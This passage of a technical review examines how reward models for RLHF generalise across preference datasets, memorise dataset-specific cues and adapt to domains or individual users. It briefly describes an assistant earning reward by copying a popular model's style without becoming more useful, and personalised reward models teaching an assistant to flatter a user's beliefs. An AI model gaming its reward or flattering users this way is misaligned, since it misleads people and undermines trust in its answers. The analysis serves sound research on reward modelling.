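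$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \min_{f,g}\;\frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ on training pairs}}{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ on test pairs}}$$

Here Δ*f* is the difference between the scores that rule *f* gives the two responses. If two rules typically disagree by 0.1 on training pairs and by 2 on test pairs, the ratio of their squared disagreements is 0.01/4, or 0.0025. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio for any two rules.

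The researchers prove that both quantities matter for a model trained on data that fit the Bradley–Terry formula. For any gap size *k*,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \text{share of test pairs with a true gap of at least } k \;-\; \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda_{\text{conn}}}$$

with high probability, where *C* shrinks as the training set grows. Larger true gaps raise the guaranteed accuracy, and so does higher connectivity.

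The four results broadly fit this account. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF produce large margins but have low connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the two datasets' emphasis on safety, since UltraFeedback mostly contains general requests. Reddit covers the test pairs better but produces smaller margins. UltraFeedback does fairly well on both measures and has the highest accuracy.

But four results are a limited test of a two-factor explanation, and the measurements have problems. Connectivity should equal 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scores only 0.0009 on its own test pairs, less than Reddit does. The measure uses the worst case among the thousands of numbers that represent the text, so it may mostly reflect chance differences between the training and test samples. The proof also concerns the true gaps, which nobody can observe,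 while the table gives the gaps a trained model produced.

GPT-5.1 agreed with only about 30% of the votes on two Reddit advice forums, probably because of something peculiar to those forums or their labels. A model trained on Reddit votes agreed with the Skywork model on 78% of the pairs Skywork had labelled. Agreement should have been low if voters across Reddit usually chose the option that a language model would reject.

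### What reward models memorise

When the training pairs leave several rules open, a reward model may settle on one that works only in that dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such rules by measuring *counterfactual memorisation*, which compares a model's prediction for a pair it trained on with the prediction it would have made without that pair:

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct choice} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct choice} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

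Suppose reward models give the chosen response an average probability of 95% when they have trained on the pair and 60% when they haven't. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. A score near zero can mean either that the models predict the choice well without training on the pair or that they fail to learn it even after training, so the researchers also analysed the two probabilities separately.

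To estimate both, Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair included in 20 of them. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English pairs from Community Alignment. They kept all of a person's pairs together when including or excluding them, so no model was tested on held-out pairs from someone whose other choices it had trained on. However, part of a pair's memorisation score may therefore come from training on the same person's other choices. They think this effect is small, because scores varied far more within one person's pairs than between people.

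They then described each response with 84 features:

- 28 emotions
- 23 conversational acts, such as apologising or giving an opinion
- 16 behaviours, such as complying, refusing or adding a disclaimer
- 9 measures of length and complexity
- 4 levels of politeness
- 3 kinds of sycophancy
- 1 measure of how human the assistant makes itself sound

The features also included information from the datasets about the judge, the model that wrote each response, and the strength of the preference. A small neural network predicted the memorisation scores from all these features, and SHAP estimated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The network explained 39% of the variation in the scores for PRISM and about a third for Community Alignment.

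In PRISM, the strongest predictor of which response people preferred was which of the 21 language models had written each one. The reward models were not given this information, but they could infer it from the style, and they relied on it heavily when judging new pairs. They often chose wrongly when a generally popular model's response lost to an unpopular model's, unless the pair had been in their training data.

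The cue is accurate on average, because the reward models ranked the 21 models in much the same order as people did. But it is a poor substitute for judging the response, and it doesn't help when both responses come from the same model, as is normal in reinforcement learning, where the assistant in training writes every response. The assistant could then earn reward by copying a popular model's habits without becoming more useful.

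In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people make up about one in seven of the judges, and nearly all joined in a second round of recruitment meant to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics, and attribute the result to how the dataset was collected. But the recruitment round and education overlap almost completely, so these judges may instead have different preferences. In that case, the models learned something real about people's preferences, which would help them on a new dataset with similar judges.

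The models learned to predict choices most confidently on training pairs where people strongly preferred one response. On unseen pairs in PRISM, the strength of the preference made little difference to their confidence. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, because a reward model should handle such easy pairs with general rules and save memorisation for difficult ones.

The PRISM result partly follows from the experiment's design, because the training loss took account of how strongly people preferred a response. The same pattern appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss ignored preference strength, although the researchers had to estimate that strength from prompts that several people had judged. Memorising difficult pairs probably wouldn't help either, because weak preferences are the least stable and the models would often be memorising noise.

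**Length and compliance.** The features for length and complexity influenced predictions at least twice as much on unseen pairs as on training pairs. On unseen pairs, the models tended to favour the longer, more elaborate response and the one that complied with the request. They had to memorise exceptions, such as a refusal that won or a chosen one-word answer. These tendencies also reflect real average preferences, since PRISM participants disliked refusals, but the models go wrong when they apply them where a short answer or a refusal would be better.

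Verhoeven and colleagues also tried the sparse autoencoder method of Movva and colleagues, using Llama's representations of the responses. They had difficulty reproducing the earlier features because many of their own were nearly identical to one another. They got more distinct features by also training the autoencoder to predict how the reward models would perform on each pair. Several of these features match the earlier study, including the use of paragraphs instead of lists and an emphasis on sustainability. The method finds broad themes fairly reliably, but the exact list of features depends on the set-up.

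The reward models had 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted about 2% of them. A smaller experiment on PRISM used models with 3 billion parameters, and their scores correlated strongly with those of the 1-billion-parameter models. The larger models memorised slightly more and were not much better on unseen pairs. Results at these sizes are weak evidence about the far larger models that developers can now use. The held-out pairs also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the study shows that reward models learn dataset-specific cues but doesn't measure how much these cues reduce accuracy on other datasets.

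### Different preferences or a misleading cue?

Suppose a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 gives a high score to a long answer with headings, but a judge from HH-RLHF prefers a two-sentence reply. HelpSteer3's judges may have liked thorough answers, while people in a live chat wanted brief ones. The reward model would then have learned a real preference, but one held by different people or for a different task. Or better language models may have used more headings, so headings predicted which answer won even though no judge cared about them.

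Both cases lower accuracy equally, but they need different fixes. If the preferences differ, the developer needs labels from the new judges or a way to specify whose preferences the reward model should predict. If the cue never mattered, the developer can remove it from the training data, which should improve accuracy for everyone.

Some researchers decide in advance which features are irrelevant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires that changing a feature that doesn't affect true quality leave the reward unchanged, and gives length as an example of such a feature. But HelpSteer2's judges were told to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, so a model that ignored length would fail to learn that preference.

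**Editing the suspected cue** shows whether the model relies on it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, remove formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the chosen response while trying to keep its content. They then check how far the reward model's score gap moves and whether its preference flips. During training, pairs with large changes count for less:

$$\text{weight} = \max(0.1,\; 1 - \text{sensitivity})$$

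The sensitivity combines the average change in the gap with a penalty for flips. A pair with a sensitivity of 0.3 keeps 70% of its normal weight.

Liu and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard questions pair a correct response in a plain style with a worse one in a more elaborate style. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way scored 91.3% on the easy questions and 41.3% on the hard ones, so on the hard questions it chose the worse, more elaborate response more often than not. The new weights raised the hard score to 50.0% and left the easy score almost unchanged.

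Calculating the sensitivities only once, before training, lowered overall accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. A pair that harms training at one stage may be harmless at another, so developers can't simply filter out the bad pairs beforehand.

Better scores on questions about correctness suggest that the model had relied on a misleading cue, but the cue may still matter in some datasets. LMArena visitors like headings and lists, so removing them may make a response worse for them. Settling the question would require showing the edited responses to the new dataset's judges. If the reward model's preference changes and the judges' choices don't, the model has learned a misleading cue.

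Le and colleagues' experiments happen to include a comparison that changes only the labels, which separates the effect of the judges from that of the prompts and responses. The new labels came from SEAM, an older method in which the larger model writes reasons based on general principles and the smaller one uses them to choose a label. Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 pairs reached 67.6% on HH-RLHF with SEAM's labels and 58.4% with the original ones. The prompts and responses came from the same dataset in both cases, so they can't be the whole reason the original labels transferred poorly.

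However, accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself fell from 79.2% with the original labels to 64.2% with the new ones. The original labels evidently contain much that helps predict the choices of HelpSteer3's own judges but not those of HH-RLHF's, which could be a difference in taste or a misleading cue. The gain for Llama was only 2 points, so the size of this effect depends heavily on the model.

Transfer between RAIL and PKU-SafeRLHF is uneven. The Llama model trained on RAIL judges 96.5% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs correctly, which leaves little room for the datasets to disagree about those pairs. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gets 81.2% on RAIL, 10 points less than the model trained on RAIL. This is more likely because PKU-SafeRLHF teaches a narrower rule, or lacks pairs that show some of the distinctions RAIL makes, than because the two datasets reward opposite things. Opposite preferences should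 lower accuracy in both directions.

By contrast, Llama loses nearly 12 points when trained on either HelpSteer3 or the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and tested on the other. This could happen because the two datasets reflect different preferences, or because each model learned its own misleading cue. None of the 24 transfers in the study falls below 50%, so within each kind of dataset the judges mostly agree on which response is better.

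An experiment could combine these approaches by having one group of people label both datasets. If most of the loss disappeared, the original judges or their instructions must have caused it; if it remained, the cause would be the prompts, the responses or what the model learned from them. Pukdee and colleagues did part of this by giving all four models the same target judge, but each model still learned from its own dataset's labels.

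### Larger models and mixed datasets

Many developers train on a mixture of datasets, which makes it harder for a model to rely on the habits of any one of them. *DynaCF* includes scores for two of Skywork's reward models from 2024, which the company trained on pairs from several public sources. They appear here beside a newer Qwen model that Liu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 alone, in the ordinary way:

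| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 93.8% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 54.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 92.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters, HelpSteer3 only | 86.9% | 67.9% | 90.3% | 49.8% |

The models trained on mixed data do better on both versions of RewardBench. On RM-Bench's hard questions, all three models score close to chance, so neither the mixture nor the extra parameters stopped an elaborate style from misleading them. The underlying language models also differ, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the training data. Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability when its training prompts resemble the test. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that models scored markedly lower on RewardBench 2, whose makers removed prompts similar to those in common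 training collections.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) ran a wider test of 24 leading reward models, using prompts that each make a different response the right one. The best model picked the right response only 49% of the time.

Mixing datasets can cancel a cue that favours a response in some datasets and counts against it in others, but it can't remove a cue that works the same way in all of them. A reward model trained on a mix of Le and colleagues' three helpfulness datasets would still learn that longer responses tend to win. Removing that cue requires pairs in which the shorter response wins.

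*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, including HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and some pairs of this kind, in which the stronger of two language models wrote the bad response and the weaker one wrote the good response. It generated these pairs to make the comparisons harder. They should also discourage a reward model from scoring responses by which model seems to have written them, the main shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues found in PRISM.

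## Do several reward models, or one that adapts, predict preferences better?

A reward model that adapts to the request or the person can predict preferences better than one pooled model. The gain reaches 16 percentage points in an experiment built around conflicting preferences, but is only one or two points in more typical conditions. There is even less evidence for using separate reward models for separate domains, because the specialised legal models in recent studies do no better overall than a good general one.

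### When the prompt states the preference

A single reward model should adapt most easily when the prompt specifies what kind of answer the person wants. Zhou and Li built RMGAP to test this. They took existing prompts in four domains (chat, writing, reasoning and safety) and had language models write four responses to each. The responses vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each of which has five levels. Any two of the four styles differ by a total of at least eight levels across these five dimensions.

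A language model then compared the four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, meant to make that response the only suitable choice. In one set, all four responses explain what "armed robbery" means. The terse, highly formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each of the 1,097 sets contains 12 prompts.

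Each response is therefore right for one kind of request and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of the four 25% of the time. Any accuracy above those figures comes from using the prompt.

Of the 24 reward models in the test, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork was the most accurate on pairs:

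| Domain | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% |
| Average | 69.97% | 49.16% |

A Qwen model with nearly 30 times as many parameters had the highest average for picking the best of four responses, at 49.27%. It ranked all four at once, and its ranking stayed the same across the three wordings of a request only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for Skywork's. Zhou and Li suggest that reasoning is difficult because the responses are all correct and differ only in style, which a proof or a program leaves less room for.

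A single score could still represent these preferences, since the prompt shows which one applies, but the models haven't learned to use the prompt this way. One likely reason is that ordinary preference data rarely contain the same two responses under prompts that reverse which one is better, so a model can fit most of the data from the responses alone.

RMGAP has a weakness as a test of human preferences, because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. The response counted as correct is the one a language model wrote the prompt to match. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the data by hand, but people making such requests might sometimes choose differently.

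### A separate model for each domain

If one reward model doesn't adjust its standards enough across domains, a developer could train one per domain. Few tests fairly compare a model trained on pooled data with a specialised one by giving both the same starting point and the same amount of data. In the closest comparison, by Calderon and colleagues, separate regressions for each domain predicted choices slightly better than a regression with one set of shared weights, but slightly worse than one with both shared and domain-specific weights.

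In law, the evidence comes from larger models, but the comparisons are less even. For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 preference pairs on Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote the scoring criteria, and a person confirmed every preference. The researchers also trained models on 39,000 other legal pairs. To make each pair, they had GPT-5.2 compare six responses to a question with an authoritative answer, then kept the best and the worst.

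| Starting model | No legal training, prompted to judge | Trained as an ordinary reward model | Trained to write verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 72.6% | 70.8% |

Legal training helped in three cases out of four. But Skywork's general reward model, which also starts from Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1%, five points more than the ordinary reward model trained on legal pairs. Skywork used far more data, so the comparison doesn't show what an equal amount of legal data would achieve. The legal pairs may also have been too narrow, since 33,000 of them came from exam questions, while the benchmark includes long documents and drafting. The most accurate judge, at 86.9%, was Claude Opus 4.7, a general model that Huang and colleagues prompted but did not train.

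In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) divided the quality of a legal answer into three parts and trained a reward model for each, again starting from Qwen3-8B. They also merged the three models by adding up the changes training had made to their parameters.

| Test | Specialised model | Merged model | Skywork's general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style: picking the reference text over a generated one | 81.8% | 69.8% | 78.5% |
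| Content: average score of the answers it picked | 66.3 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Reasoning: average score of the answers it picked | 50.5 | 46.8 | 50.2 |

The specialised models do better on style, worse on content and about the same on reasoning. Merging them means running one model instead of three, but it lowered accuracy on style by 12 points. The training labels came from fixed rules and a language model, so the results show how well a reward model can learn legal standards but provide little evidence of what lawyers prefer.

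Specialised training can also improve judgements outside the specialism. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code. On RM-Bench, it beat an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on code (76.9% to 73.6%), chat (83.0% to 80.6%) and mathematics (79.9% to 75.0%). The model may have learned to check answers more carefully in general, or it may have started from a stronger language model. Learning what programmers in particular want would not explain its lead on chat.

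### Criteria written for each prompt

Instead of training a specialist, a developer can tell a general model what to look for. In a *rubric-based reward*, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and a language model checks the response against each of them. A common version is a weighted share of the criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

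Here *c* is 1 if response *y* meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the importance of that criterion. Suppose a tenant asks how to end a lease, and the rubric weights stating the notice period at 3 and using plain language at 1. A response that states the notice period in dense legal prose scores 0.75.

Gunjal and colleagues proposed this kind of reward in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) for subjects in which software can't check the answer. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning with rubrics for 10,000 writing tasks raised a small model's score on a writing benchmark from 33.7 to 67.4. The model had no earlier training as an assistant, so another reward might also have improved it greatly, and the experiment didn't include an ordinary reward model for comparison.

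The benefit depends on who writes the criteria. Huang and colleagues had five language models write a short rubric for each legal question before judging the responses. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for four of the models and fell by almost 9 points for Kimi K2.5. The researchers think the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, which miss the legal point at issue. When the same five models received a reference answer instead, their accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points. But the benchmark favours this kind of help, because the legal annotators had used the reference answers to write the criteria behind the labels.

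Rubrics also produce many ties between responses of different quality, as Cai and colleagues found with rubrics that apply to legal answers in general. Reward models trained on pairs labelled with these rubrics did better than the rubrics themselves on all three tests. On content, for example, the answers picked by the reward model scored 66.3, while those picked by the rubric scored 60.3. A rubric may therefore be more useful for labelling training data than for scoring responses directly.

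### Several scores and a gate

A reward model can also produce several scores and weight them differently for each prompt. ArmoRM, from 2024, learned from more than 500,000 ratings of named qualities such as helpfulness, and a small network called a gate set the weights. Such ratings are expensive to collect, and the model can't use a quality that nobody listed.

Shen and colleagues designed MiCRo to learn the separate scores from ordinary choices. It assumes that each choice comes from one of *K* hidden groups of people:

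$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\;\sigma\big(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big)$$

Each group *k* has its own score, *r*ₖ. The gate calculates the weights *w* from the prompt, and they add up to 1. For the judges in the earlier example, split 60–40 over lists and paragraphs, a mixture with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 predicts the correct overall win rate while representing the two preferences separately. But it can't identify a particular user's group from the prompt alone.

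MiCRo therefore has a second stage, in which the gate also receives a description of what the user wants, such as scientific rigour. This stage needs labelled examples, and Shen and colleagues used 50 for each quality. For every example, the method gives more weight to the scores that predicted the choice well:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; w_k \; p_k^{1/\tau}$$

Here *p* is the probability that score *k* assigned to the actual choice, and τ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two scores start with equal weights, τ is 1, and the scores assigned probabilities of 80% and 40% to that choice. Their new weights are two thirds and one third. The gate then learns to produce such weights from the prompt and the description.

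The researchers froze a 3-billion-parameter reward model and trained only the scoring layers and the gate. Each pair in the main test set, RPR, comes with a stated criterion, such as humour or factual accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Single score | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| A mixture of about 700,000 ordinary pairs | RPR | 80.0% | 81.1% |

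The 16-point gain in the first row apparently arose because the single score had learned to favour the entertaining response whatever the criterion. It was right on 88% of the pairs judged for humour but only 33% of those judged for scientific rigour. The training data made this more likely, because the researchers had removed every pair on which the criteria agreed. After training on the large ordinary mixture, the single score reached 80.0%, and MiCRo added only one point.

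MiCRo also learned from a few hundred examples with descriptions that the single-score model did not receive. A single reward model can take a stated criterion as part of its prompt, so one trained on the same descriptions would be a fairer baseline. ArmoRM, which learned from much more detailed labels, scored higher than MiCRo on RPR (84.0%) but lower on HelpSteer2 (71.1%).

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short clips of movement. With four scores and a gate, the robots averaged 84.3 on walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 with one score. The difference was negligible when the labels came from 10 annotators and large when they came from 100. This fits the idea that several scores help when the labels contain many conflicting standards, although judging a robot's gait is very different from judging an essay.

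### Weights for each person

When a preference depends on the judge, a reward model needs information about the judge. One option is to group similar people and train a model for each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) tested this with 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A single model for all of them predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the models for the two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three results are close to chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether grouping helps.

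Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose sharing most of the model and giving each person only a short list of weights:

$$r_h(x,y) = w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + w_{h,2}\,\phi_2(x,y) + \dots + w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(x,y)$$

The features φ are the same for everyone, but each person *h* has their own weights *w*. If one feature measured the use of lists, someone who likes lists would have a positive weight on it and someone who dislikes them a negative one. The network learns the features, so nobody has to name them. The training data must link each choice to an anonymous code for the person who made it. For a new user, the features stay fixed, and a logistic regression estimates the weights from a few dozen of that user's choices.

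The team, at Google DeepMind, also worked out how many judges such a model needs. Suppose *m* judges label *n* pairs each. The likely gap between the model's error on the training data and its error across the whole population is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

The first *V* measures how much the error varies from pair to pair for the same person, and the second measures how much the average error varies between people. Extra labels from the same judges reduce only the first part. With 10,000 labels and equal variances, the limit for 1,000 judges giving 10 labels each is about a third of the limit for 100 judges giving 100 each. The limit is lowest with one label per judge, but one choice is very little evidence of a person's weights.

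Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given 10 choices by a new person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. The researchers also adjusted the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to the same 10 choices, but this didn't improve its predictions. Pooled training had apparently not kept the features on which people differed, so a developer can't easily add personal weights afterwards. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, did no better than chance when given 10 of the person's choices as examples, though newer models may do better.

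The simulation suits the method because the simulated choices follow a weighted sum of features. It also puts pooled models at a disadvantage, because opposing preferences can cancel out. In a more realistic test, reward models trained on human choices stood in for people. After 50 examples, the adaptive model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the test contained much more disagreement than ordinary data.

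A model can also adapt without further training by taking a person's earlier choices as part of its input. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that this can fail for people unlike those in the training data, even with unlimited examples. It can fail because choices barely change as a strong preference gets stronger. If one response scores 4 points higher than another, a person chooses it 98% of the time, and doubling the gap to 8 raises that only to almost 100%.

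They suggest also recording how long people take, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the two measurements together give the score gap:

$$\text{score gap} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

A choice counts as 1 for A and −1 for B. With a gap of 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23 units. Dividing the average choice by the average time and halving the result gives 1. With a gap of 4, the averages are 0.96 and 0.12, and the same calculation gives 4.

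Sun and colleagues' proof concerns a simplified one-layer network, so they overstate their result when they call adaptation from choices alone fundamentally impossible. If the features are known and the Bradley–Terry model holds, a logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough ordinary choices.

The test on real people used 42 participants who chose between pairs of snacks. It compared predictions with and without response times but did not include a pooled model. For participants unlike those in training, 16 examples gave an accuracy of 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. The model also had each participant's own ratings of the foods, which a chatbot's reward model would not have. Response times would also be harder to interpret for a chatbot, because they would include the time spent reading two long answers.

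### What adapting costs

Training separate reward models leaves each one with less data. If a developer splits 40,000 preference pairs equally among eight domains, each model gets 5,000, and in practice the rarer domains get fewer. Sharing features or most of the network reduces this problem, which is one reason to prefer those designs to fully separate models.

A system with several models or scores must also choose between them correctly. Suppose two specialists are right 75% of the time in their own domain and 60% in the other, while a pooled model is right 72% of the time in both. The system must send at least 80% of prompts to the right specialist to match the pooled model. Poor choices seem to lower MiCRo's accuracy. When Shen and colleagues picked the best of its scores for each criterion in RPR, accuracy averaged 92.1%, about 10 points higher than when the gate set the weights. They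 used the test results to pick the best scores, so the gate's true shortfall is probably somewhat smaller.

A prompt from a new domain has no specialist model, and a gate may give it unsuitable weights, so developers can keep a general model for these cases. The regressions of Calderon and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because their shared weights worked about as well in an unseen domain as in familiar ones.

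Adapting to individuals carries a different risk. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to reward answers that match their beliefs. In a pooled model, these preferences partly cancel out when people hold opposing beliefs. A personal reward model can learn what one user believes and score responses that agree more highly, and an assistant trained on those scores would learn to flatter that user's views.

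A separate score may also capture a harmful preference, such as some LMArena visitors' preference for responses that complied with toxic requests. Shen and colleagues recommend testing each score on safety datasets and switching off any that often favours the rejected response. This is an advantage over a pooled model, which would mix the harmful preference with all the others.

### Adapting only some features

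Developers can limit the risk of flattery by deciding which preferences the model may adapt to. Movva and colleagues tried this on Community Alignment with the feature that divided judges most, the use of paragraphs instead of lists. They fitted a general model to the half of the judges who had labelled the least. For each remaining judge, they used 1 to 16 conversations to estimate a personal weight for this feature. The estimate started at the general weight and moved away from it as evidence accumulated. All other weights stayed the same for everyone.

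The method predicted the judges' remaining choices better as the number of conversations grew, and with 16 conversations the AUC was 1.1% higher. With only a few, it worked better when the researchers picked conversations in which the two responses differed most in format.

The improvement is reliable but small, as expected from changing one weight. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that personalising everything might predict choices better, but they argue against personalising political and other value-laden features, because doing so could draw people into echo chambers and because people's choices don't always match what they say they want. Someone who gets paragraphs instead of a list can easily see what the model has changed, and loses little if its prediction was wrong.
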